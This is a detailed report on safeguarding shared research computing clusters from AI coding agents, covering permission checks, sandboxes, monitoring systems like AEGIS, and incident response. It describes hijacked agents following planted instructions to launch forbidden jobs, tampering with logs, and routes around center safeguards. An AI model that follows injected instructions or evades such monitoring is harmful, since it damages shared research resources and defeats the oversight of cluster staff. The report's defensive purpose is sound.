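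A context file gives the agent the missing facts at the start of each session. Purdue's example tells agents that every job needs a time limit and that the cluster deletes files from scratch storage after 30 days. Lentner explains that each harness looks for such files in slightly different places, so the staff write the same content into all of them. NERSC maintains a file for Claude Code, and users can add their own preferences to it.

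Neither center appears to have measured how many mistakes its file prevents. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that the wording of instructions matters. Metere, who works for the security company Enclawed, had 16 agents each run a simulation at an assigned temperature. Four agents used the right temperature when the instructions described the settings in prose, and 15 did when the instructions gave the exact command and short file paths. Metere also fixed some software problems between the runs, so the wording may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a center would probably benefit from putting working commands in its context file as well as descriptions.

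A context file cannot block an agent's actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that such files influence only the model, and that text the model reads later can override them. The paper covers general-purpose assistants and excludes coding agents, but a context file on a cluster works the same way. NERSC tells users that its file "does not guarantee correct behavior".

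Context files place almost no burden on users, but the center has to keep them accurate because an outdated instruction could mislead every agent on the cluster.

### Checks before each action

CARC, the University of Southern California's computing center, adds three layers of safeguards to Claude Code and Codex on its login and compute nodes. The layers combine advice with checks that the model cannot override. Users do not have to install or configure anything.

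- **A context file** describes the filesystems, storage quotas and software, explains how to check a job's settings before submitting it, and lists files and directories to avoid. CARC calls this layer guidance, not a hard stop.
- **Fixed permission rules** allow some actions, forbid others and require the user's approval for the rest. They forbid reading private SSH keys and changing system files. They also disable the mode in which an agent skips approval. Only an administrator can change the files that contain these rules, so users cannot loosen them in the supported versions of the two harnesses.
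- **A live check** examines each command or file path before the harness acts on it. It then blocks the action, asks the user or lets it proceed, and records the decision in a log. It handles rules that depend on circumstances, such as which node the agent is on or whose directory a command would change.

The live check blocks an agent from starting a large parallel program or a Jupyter server on a login node and returns an instruction to run it as a job instead. An ordinary Python script might be a quick test or a long computation, so it runs only if the user confirms it. Editing files and routine version control need no approval. The check also blocks destructive commands against another group's project directory, even if the file permissions would allow them.

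The user sees each job script before the agent submits it and can check the account and resources the script requests. This should cause much less approval fatigue than a prompt for every command. At Harvard, agents took a median of 16.3 minutes between attempts at a job, so an agent at that pace would need approval about four times an hour. If a third of its commands needed approval, it would need approval about 70 times an hour.

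CARC tested the live check with an automated program that sent it hundreds of simulated actions and confirmed that it blocked, questioned or allowed each one as expected, without carrying any out. Then, during a maintenance period, staff put the agents through more than sixty real scenarios on the cluster and adjusted the rules in response.

CARC's own team designed and ran these tests. The team does not report how many scenarios went wrong before the adjustments, or whether it tried the adjusted rules on new scenarios. The tests are good evidence that the check does what the staff intended in the cases they anticipated, but they do not measure how many harmful commands it stops in daily use or how often it interrupts legitimate work. CARC asks users to report such interruptions.

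The main limitation, as CARC acknowledges, is that users can install their own copy of a harness. Purdue withdrew its permission settings because of the same problem. CARC's system is therefore best at preventing accidents by researchers who are willing to use the supported version.

### Sandboxes and containers

An approval prompt leaves the decision to a person, who may be tired or may not understand the command. A sandbox sets limits that the operating system enforces even when nobody is paying attention. NERSC explains that the sandbox determines what an agent can do, while the approval policy determines when it has to stop and ask for permission. The sandbox must apply the same limits to every program the agent starts, or it is much weaker than it looks.

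Claude Code has an optional sandbox that restricts which files and internet addresses its shell commands can reach. According to NERSC, an organization's settings override a user's own, so a center could presumably turn the sandbox on for everyone who uses the supported version.

In the mode that NERSC recommends for everyday work, an agent can write only inside its working directory, so the biologist first copies in any files from shared project storage that the agent needs to change. The agent can then damage the copies but not the originals. Copying a few scripts is quick, but copying several terabytes of data would take time and use up her quota. Working on copies also does not protect the data's confidentiality.

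A container can provide a stricter sandbox. For users who want an agent to work without approval prompts, NERSC suggests a container with no network access and read-only data. The agent could not delete the original data or send them to an outside server. It also could not download packages or reach a commercial model from inside the container, and it normally could not contact the scheduler, so this setup suits testing code or analyzing data better than managing jobs. Researchers ran 12 Claude Code agents on a university cluster in separate containers with read-only data, which is a workable compromise for a well-defined task.

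Containers bring risks of their own. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, warn that a container may include vulnerable software that some auditing tools cannot detect. A badly configured container system can help an intruder gain root access. Containers also normally share the node's Linux kernel, so a serious kernel flaw can defeat their isolation. In its notice about Copy Fail, one such flaw, the University of Toronto described it as a way to escape containers as well as gain root.

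Pirch and colleagues found a more basic weakness. All four assistants they tested enforced limits on file access with the same privileges they used to process incoming text. The researchers recommend using established operating-system techniques to separate the part that enforces a limit from the part it restrains. On a cluster, this supports having the center or the operating system enforce limits, rather than the agent's own software.

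### The gap for agents that run elsewhere

A harness that runs on the biologist's laptop does not load the center's settings. The cluster receives a login with a valid key, followed by ordinary commands, so NERSC's safeguards for agents do not apply. They do apply in the arrangement NERSC prefers, where the agent runs on a login node and the app on the laptop is only its interface.

The table shows how far each safeguard reaches.

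| Safeguard | Supported harness on the cluster | User's own copy on the cluster | Harness on a laptop, using SSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context file | Yes | If the harness looks for it | If the user supplies it |
| Center's permission rules and live check | Yes | Not reliably | No |
| Sandbox built into the harness | If turned on | If the user turns it on | Not for commands on the cluster |
| File permissions, quotas and scheduler limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
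| Limits on the cluster's outgoing connections | Yes | Yes | Only for programs running on the cluster |

If an agent on a laptop reads a file on the cluster over SSH, the contents go to the laptop and then to the model's provider. Blocking the provider's address on the cluster would not prevent this.

A center could forbid such connections, but it would have trouble telling them apart from the user's own. NERSC says it has started deploying system-wide safeguards against more troublesome behavior by agents, but does not describe them. Its warning implies that at least some of these safeguards do not cover agents on laptops. For those agents, a center has to rely mainly on account-wide limits.

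### A few fixed operations instead of a shell

A center can also limit an agent to a short list of operations, such as submitting a job from an approved template or checking a job's status. Without a shell, the agent cannot delete an arbitrary directory or start a server.

Purdue has built a tool server for its clusters, a program that gives an agent a set of named operations. Some operations submit and cancel jobs, report storage quotas or search more than 400 pages of the center's documentation. Purdue built the server to make agents better informed, which should reduce guesswork. But the list in Lentner's slides also includes an operation that runs any command, so the server does little to confine an agent, which can still do whatever the user could do over SSH.

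Other systems are stricter. Metere compares 23 of them with Enclawed's own product and so has a reason to stress their shortcomings, but the descriptions are still useful. LARA-HPC, which researchers have used on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, gives agents no shell access. Agents can fill in only limited parts of a job template that the user supplies, and each job must pass a trial run before submission. An independent developer's tool server, dtu-hpc-mcp, allows only listed operations and caps the resources each job can request. It has no tests, and when Metere checked in October 2026, its code had not changed since July. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's S3M limits each access token to a single project and checks requests against that project's allocation.

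These interfaces restrict an agent only if it has no other way to reach the cluster. If the agent can use the biologist's SSH key, it can bypass the interface and log in as she does. The center or the user therefore has to give the agent a credential that works only with the interface, as Oak Ridge's tokens are meant to.

Narrow interfaces make agents less flexible. An agent looking for the cause of a failed simulation may need to read several files, change the code and compile it again. The agent that sped up a landslide program on NCShare could not have done so by filling in job templates. Narrow interfaces are better suited to routine work, such as running the same analysis on each new dataset.

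A permitted job can also be scientifically wrong. In one of Metere's tests, every job that ran was permitted, but only five of the 16 agents reported a pressure within 1 percent of their own simulation's output. Some gave a sum instead of an average, and others gave no result. Even a researcher who trusted the system to prevent harmful jobs would have had to check every number.

### Network limits and separate zones

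The safeguards that depend least on the harness are built into the cluster's network. In NIST's 2024 guide, Guo and colleagues divide a cluster into four zones, for user logins, computing, storage and management (which includes the scheduler). They strongly recommend separate physical networks for different purposes, so that a machine connects only to the ones it needs. The guide is final, but they describe it as conceptual and not a checklist.

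The more detailed document is NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), a version of NIST's general security catalog for research clusters. The final version, which NIST released on May 4, 2026, adapts 60 of the catalog's security measures. Its summary mentions AI only as models that clusters train and need to protect.

*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft whose final wording may differ, describes who may enter each zone. Only administrators can log in to the management and storage zones. Users can reach a compute node only when the scheduler has assigned it to them, and connections from outside go through the login zone.

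These barriers apply to every agent, including one running on a laptop. They can keep an agent with an ordinary account away from the machines that run the scheduler and the storage system. They do not stop it from flooding the scheduler with permitted requests or deleting files the user can write to, because users need to be able to send requests and delete files. Most of the accidents at Harvard could have happened on a cluster with perfectly separated zones.

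A center cannot easily ban unapproved copies of a harness. According to the draft, a list of permitted programs may be impractical where users bring in or write their own software, because the list would need constant updates. The draft recommends isolating users from one another and keeping their software out of the management and storage zones.

Limits on outgoing connections can reduce leaks and keep agents from fetching hostile material. A center could, for example, send all traffic from its compute nodes through a server that permits only approved addresses. This would affect researchers' work, since 77.2 percent of agent users at Harvard had an agent that fetched something from outside. The approved list would have to include common sources of code and packages, which attackers also use. If the list included a model provider, an agent could still send protected data to that provider.

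A center can apply strict limits to sensitive projects and looser ones elsewhere. Guo and colleagues advise against a single set of rules for every node, partly because security measures can slow a cluster down. They also recommend designing security into a cluster from the start, since tools added later tend to reduce performance more.

### AEGIS: comparing an agent's actions with its task

File permissions define what a user may do across all her projects, but an agent usually needs much less access for a single task. AEGIS, a research prototype from Texas Tech University and the chip company NVIDIA, is designed to limit an agent to the access its task requires.

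In AEGIS, each agent has a profile that lists the files, internet addresses and programs it may use, and how much data it may send. Users can write the profile themselves, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task. Software on each compute node records what the agent does and reports to a central program once a second. If the agent breaks a rule, AEGIS can slow it down, cut off its access to shared storage, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

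Li and colleagues designed the system and tested it in simulation against only four kinds of attack, which they also designed. The rules alone caught three of the four, which gives the paper's 75 percent detection rate. With signatures, which are patterns from known attacks, the system caught all four.

Turning off any one of three other checks also caused AEGIS to miss exactly one attack. Each check seems to match one of the attacks the researchers had prepared, so the results are weak evidence of how AEGIS would handle kinds of attack they had not anticipated. For comparison, the researchers' versions of strict sandboxing, file monitoring and data-leak detection each caught two of the four attacks.

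AEGIS also ran on a real 256-core server, where it detected each attack in all three trials, typically after half a second. It does not prevent the first forbidden action, so some data can leave before it responds. The median loss in these trials was at most about 500 bytes, but a faster transfer could leak far more in the same time.

The central checking program used about 0.04 percent of the server's processor time. Recording the agent's actions added more overhead. In stress tests that only opened or read files, opening took 24 percent longer and reading took 28 percent longer. Li and colleagues regard these as upper limits. In their simulations of mixed work, the total overhead rose from 1.1 percent with 10 agents to 4 percent with 500.

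False alarms could be a bigger problem than speed. AEGIS raised none during 42 legitimate actions in six test workflows. That is a small sample, about as many commands as one Harvard agent issued in 12 minutes of a typical session. Even if 7 percent of legitimate actions caused a false alarm, there would be roughly a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 42:

0.93^42 ≈ 0.05

At Harvard's median of 212 commands an hour, a 7 percent rate would mean about 15 false alarms an hour for each agent. The true rate may be far lower, but a center would need to know it before letting the system suspend users' jobs.

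Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS will miss a violation if a profile is too permissive. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar problem may not know in advance which files the agent will need, which can make a strict profile hard to write. AEGIS also assumes that the attacker does not have root on the node. It ties each profile to a job, so it does not cover an agent that works from a laptop.

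### Supervising every process of a job

The system that Metere described in October 2026 checks an agent's request to start a job and supervises the job while it runs. A gate compares each request with a written policy and rejects anything it cannot fully interpret. The gate does not use a language model to decide, so an auditor can later reproduce its decisions.

Metere's system puts a small supervising program around each process in a cluster job. The process may continue only while it holds a short-term permission, which a group of coordinating programs renews. The supervisor pauses the process if the permission runs out and kills it if a security device attached to the machine reports tampering.

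Metere designed the tests and ran them all on a single computer with 16 processor cores. Supervising a 16-process simulation had no measurable effect on the calculation time, which was 12.49 seconds without supervision and 12.45 seconds with it. Supervision added about three seconds to starting and finishing the job, which is less than 0.1 percent of an hour-long job but at least 5 percent of any job that finishes within a minute, as about a third of agents' jobs at Harvard did.

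To test the gate, Metere ran 16 agents on a small open model and planted harmful instructions for four of them. Over five runs, those four agents tried 24 times to start a forbidden job. The gate rejected all 24 attempts and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. However, the policy was very simple, since each agent could run only one program, as a single process. A researcher who uses dozens of programs would need a much longer policy, with more chances to block legitimate jobs or allow forbidden ones by mistake.

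The real agents also exposed six faults that had not appeared in tests with scripted jobs. In one, pausing or stopping an agent had no effect on the simulation it had started. Metere fixed all six before the final measurements. The system has not yet run across several machines on a real cluster network.

The software runs under the user's account, so it is easy to try, and an administrator does not have to change the scheduler or the operating system. But running under that account also means the software does not fully protect against someone who controls the account on a compute node. For stronger protection, a center would have to run the supervisor under a separate account, which requires administrator rights.

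Reduced availability is another drawback. When Metere shut down two of the four coordinating programs, all 16 agents paused within about eight seconds and resumed only after the programs restarted. Pausing is the safe response, but a fault in the security system could interrupt a lot of research on a busy cluster.

### What could a small center adopt now?

A center with only a few staff should probably begin with account-wide limits, because they work however an agent reaches the cluster. These include caps on each user's processes on login nodes, limits on requests to the scheduler, and a second login factor combined with short-lived keys. Lentner argues that agents are a reason to strengthen such existing protections rather than invent new ones. This is sensible for a small center because its staff already know how these protections fail.

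A context file is also worth providing right away. The center can start with the rules that agents break most often and give a working command for each common task. It should not rely on the file to protect against a hijacked agent.

CARC's permission rules and live check are the next step for a center that can maintain them. Staff would have to adapt the rules to their own storage and nodes and retest them whenever a harness changes. A ready-made container with read-only data may be easier to maintain, and it would help researchers who want to leave an agent working unattended. Either way, the center needs to tell users that the protection doesn't apply if they run a different copy of the harness or connect an agent from a laptop.

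Separating the network into zones is well-established practice, but rebuilding an existing cluster because of agents would be expensive. A small center could instead check that ordinary accounts cannot reach its management machines, and require fuller separation when it buys its next cluster. Narrow interfaces are practical now for a few repetitive workflows, but no existing interface can replace the shell for everything researchers do.

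Both AEGIS and Metere's system need independent tests on a cluster with many users before a center uses either to stop jobs. Metere's gate has a mode that blocks nothing but records what it would have rejected. A center could run the gate in this mode with a few volunteers for several weeks and count how many legitimate jobs it would have rejected.

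## How can a center detect, contain and recover from an incident?

No set of safeguards stops everything, so a center also has to decide who may shut the cluster down, whom to warn and how to get it running again. When intruders reached the University of Bath's cluster, Balena, in May 2020, the university had no plan for a security incident on it. The cluster's manager was on paternity leave, and no IT staff were on campus because of the pandemic.

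### The response at Bath

Davenport's timeline begins at 11:23 p.m. on Monday, May 11, when the manager forwarded Balena's system administrator an email about trouble at ARCHER, the national supercomputer. The subject line did not sound urgent. Fourteen hours later, a research software engineer, the university's IT security manager and the administrator formed a response team. They asked Davenport to lead it. He was the cluster's academic lead, a role that was not on any organization chart.

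By 4:16 p.m. on Tuesday the security manager had notified the national response team for universities. At 6:04 the administrator saw no sign that anyone had gained root access, but recommended blocking outgoing connections from Balena. Davenport authorized the block three minutes later and emailed all the users within the hour. On Wednesday at 2:40 p.m. the administrator concluded that intruders had compromised the cluster. The security manager agreed, and by 3:27 users had been notified by email that the cluster was offline.

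The team could act within 47 minutes because the people who understood the cluster could also shut it down. It was much worse at keeping the university's leadership informed. On May 19 the pro-vice-chancellor for research asked for an update after hearing a rumor. Davenport writes that news had gone no higher than the IT director, and that the chief executive was "pretty angry". The team had also found on Wednesday morning that the mail system was treating its messages about the incident as spam.

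Davenport required only people who had used Balena between May 3 and 15 to change their passwords. Standard practice would have been to require this of all 25,000 people at the university, days before its first online exams. He knew that the students who had used Balena had no exams in the first week, and the service desk opened on Friday night and Saturday to help. The decision was a gamble because staff, though they had no evidence that the intruders had recorded passwords, could not prove they hadn't.

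Rebuilding Balena took most of the time it was closed. The company that had assembled it had gone out of business, and the administrator had trouble with the storage system when trying to install a newer version of Linux. On May 20 the team settled for the old version with updates. The flaw was still unidentified, so the newer version might not have kept the intruders out either. Balena reopened on May 22 at 3:19 p.m., almost exactly nine days after it closed.

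### Why recovery is slow and rarely certain

*Pushing Boulders Uphill*, a paper by Locasto, Burnside and Bethea from the 2009 LISA conference for system administrators, describes three break-ins at one university research department. The department had about 1,000 computers, including several clusters, and an IT staff of three to five.

In March 2007, failed attempts to gain root on several workstations set off alerts. The attacker kept changing his method, so staff could not tell whether an attempt had worked, and an intruder with root could have altered the logs. The safest response was to reinstall every vulnerable machine. Each installation took half a day and the network could handle at most five at once, so reinstalling 150 workstations would have taken about 15 days in the middle of a semester. Staff instead reinstalled one machine and copied it to the others. They checked the servers,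 found nothing and put them back into service. Some staff still doubted that they had removed the attacker.

The second intrusion, in December, looked like a hardware problem. Four graphics machines kept crashing, and then so did the two servers that distributed software to all 150 workstations. Staff blamed a driver and a recent update. A week after the servers first crashed, a basic command failed in a way that made no sense, and staff found that someone had replaced system files. The distribution servers had probably been spreading the intruder's software every night. In March 2008, a staff member looking into a professor's complaint about missing storage found an unfamiliar administrator account on a web server.

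Staff or users noticed all three intrusions through side effects. The department had no intrusion detection system, so these cases are weak evidence of how well one would have worked. But faults and break-ins can be hard to tell apart. Topping (2026) reports in *University of California, Berkeley, takes several systems offline after suspicious activity* that service problems there went back to August 18, and that nobody had established whether they were connected to the September shutdown.

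Investigating an incident properly takes machines away from people who need them. Locasto and colleagues found that staff had to choose between studying a compromised server and returning it to service, and reinstalling it quickly can erase evidence of where the intruder went next. Staff memories were not a reliable substitute for written records. When the researchers interviewed the staff less than a month after the December attack, two of them disagreed about when and how they had discovered it, and a third thought it was a continuation of the attack in March. The recovery plan was on a whiteboard that someone later erased.

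This case involved one department, and a modern cluster can reinstall its compute nodes much faster. But Bath's nine days suggest that the other parts of recovery are still slow.

### What agents make harder

Suppose the biologist's account deletes a shared directory at 3 a.m. She may have done it herself, her agent may have made a mistake, someone may have hijacked the agent, or an intruder may have her key. The logs show her account in every case, but the right response differs. Issuing a new key shuts out an intruder who copied the old one, but not a hijacked agent, which can use the new key.

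The tracing method that Zheng and colleagues used can answer part of this question, but only if the center was recording before the incident began, because the links between programs are usually lost once the programs exit.

Staff cannot reconstruct what an agent did by rerunning its session, because the same prompt can produce different actions, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies warn in joint guidance. The model's choices vary partly by chance, and the files it reads may have changed since the first run. Zheng and colleagues point out that rerunning the session could also do harm by submitting the same jobs again.

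Stopping the agent may not stop its work either. In tests described in *Diamond Agent* (2026), Claude Code and Codex each submitted a job to a cluster at NCSA and then went inactive. An outside service monitored the jobs and woke each agent when its job finished, roughly 40 minutes later in one test and 85 in the other. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* also ended its turn after each submission, while training ran for minutes to days. An administrator looking for a running agent during those periods would have found only an ordinary job. If a service like the one in *Diamond Agent* were monitoring the job, canceling it might wake the agent.

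### Records, labels and a way to stop everything

The harness records information the cluster lacks, including the user's request, each command and the output the model saw. But if the records are in the user's home directory, as Claude Code's are, an intruder or a hijacked agent could alter them. The six agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. A center could copy the harness's records to storage that users cannot change. The center would then hold a second copy of everything the agent had read, including unpublished data and perhaps passwords, so it should let only a few people open that copy.

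When an agent runs on a user's laptop, the center has to ask the user for the records. The University of Arizona already expects researchers to help its staff work out what an agent did.

A supported harness could also give each session a label and attach it to every job the agent submits. Staff could then cancel that session's jobs without affecting the ones the biologist submitted by hand. A hijacked agent might leave the label off, and a user's own copy of the harness might never add it, so an unlabeled job could still have come from an agent.

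To stop an agent, staff should first block new jobs from its account, then stop the agent and anything that could restart it, and only then deal with the jobs it has already submitted. If they cancel those jobs first, the agent may treat this as an ordinary failure and resubmit them. EGI advises saving what a suspicious program holds in memory and on disk before killing it. It also tells centers to disconnect compromised machines from the network but not to switch them off or restart them.

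### Suspending accounts and replacing keys

A center should decide in advance who may suspend an account when nobody can reach its owner. Arizona's policy treats stopping an agent and restricting its owner's access as separate steps. This makes sense because staff will act sooner if stopping an agent doesn't amount to accusing its owner.

EGI's response team, EGI CSIRT, keeps an emergency suspension list for accounts it has linked to malicious behavior or a policy violation. It asks the owner whether the activity was legitimate, unless asking would hinder the investigation. An account comes off the list once it is no longer a threat, usually after the owner has new credentials. The owner's answer is especially useful when an agent has been using the account, since she may be the only person who knows which commands she ran herself. Staff should contact her by phone or another channel that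 does not depend on the suspect account.

Centers also need a separate channel for sending new credentials. After the December 2007 break-in, the department's administrator sent new passwords by text message. Locasto and colleagues put the cost at about ten cents per message for roughly 1,000 users.

The center also has to decide how many people must replace their credentials. ARCHER's operators replaced everyone's, while Bath limited the change to recent users. Bath's approach depends on knowing when the intrusion began. If staff cannot establish that from the logs, replacing every credential is safer. Either way, staff should first stop the agent and close open sessions, or the agent may read the new credentials as soon as they arrive. The center can replace only the credentials it controls, so users have to cancel their own tokens for code hosts and model providers. A list prepared beforehand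 would help them remember which tokens an agent could have read.

### Warning other sites

In 2020, whether a center received a warning depended on luck. Davenport reports that word passed from the Jülich center to the German branch of Cray, ARCHER's manufacturer, then to Cray's British branch, and then to ARCHER's operators. Britain's regional centers kept information to themselves, so universities without a link to one were much worse off than Bath.

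EGI requires its centers to inform their own security team, their national security officer and EGI CSIRT within four hours of discovering a suspected incident, and to isolate affected systems within a day. IRIS (2021), a British research computing infrastructure, sets similar deadlines. The first message can be very short. The sample in EGI's *How to report a security incident* includes the address of one suspicious login, a note that the extent is unclear and a request for every site to check for the same address. EGI usually forwards such a message unchanged to all its security contacts. A full report follows within a month of the incident's resolution.

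EGI counts its deadlines in normal working hours. A center with a nine-to-five day that discovered an intrusion at 4 p.m. on Friday could report it at noon on Monday and still meet the deadline. In those 68 hours, one agent working at the median Harvard rate would have issued more than 14,000 commands. The agents at Hugging Face did much of their work over a weekend.

A warning to other sites about a hijacked agent would also need to name the package, file or extension that carried the malicious instructions. A list of suspicious addresses would not help them find the agent, because it logs in from its owner's usual address. The sender should describe the malicious instructions rather than paste them, in case a recipient has an agent that reads email.

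Sharing records can also help centers find the intruder. According to McLaughlin's report of a talk by Barlow, NCSA staff manually traced the TeraGrid attacker in 2004 through compromised machines in the United States, France and Croatia to the teenager in Sweden. The teenager had posted pictures of his desktop online, with open windows showing a computer he had no right to use.

Response teams have published little about agents. EGI offers guides to collecting evidence and recovering from an incident, but does not appear to have issued any guidance on agents in 2026. In the United States, Trusted CI helps secure research facilities funded by the National Science Foundation, and has funding of $6 million a year through September 2029, according to Berkeley Lab. In February it started a project on the secure use of AI because standardized guidance was lacking (Diaz-Gonzalez 2026, *Trusted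 CI News and Notes-February 2026*). In April the project was still looking for people to interview (Diaz-Gonzalez 2026, *Trusted CI Newsletter*). Trusted CI also runs workshops on analyzing logs and rehearsing incidents, which a small center could use now.

The six agencies' guidance dates from May 1, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). It tells organizations to write and test procedures to detect, contain and recover from the compromise of an agent. It is written for government, industry and critical infrastructure, and does not cover schedulers or jobs that keep running after the agent stops.

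### How quickly should a center suspend?

Software can suspend an account within seconds, at any hour, but suspension can destroy weeks of work. A job that has not saved its progress has to start again, and an agent that has been running for a week or more loses what it had learned about which approaches failed. Zheng and colleagues explain that a center cannot simply save and restore an agent like an ordinary program, because the agent's work depends on files, jobs and outside services that keep changing.

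A rough rule is to let software act alone only if

p × D > L

where p is the chance that the alert is real, D is the damage that acting now would prevent compared with waiting for a person, and L is the work that the action destroys. If one alert in 20 is real, the damage prevented has to be more than 20 times the work lost. No center has published these numbers for agents, but the rule still helps in choosing between measures. Blocking new jobs and outgoing connections destroys little, so software could do both on fairly weak evidence. Killing a simulation that has run for six days should normally wait for a person, unless the job itself is doing the damage. The center then needs someone who can answer at night and has the authority to decide.
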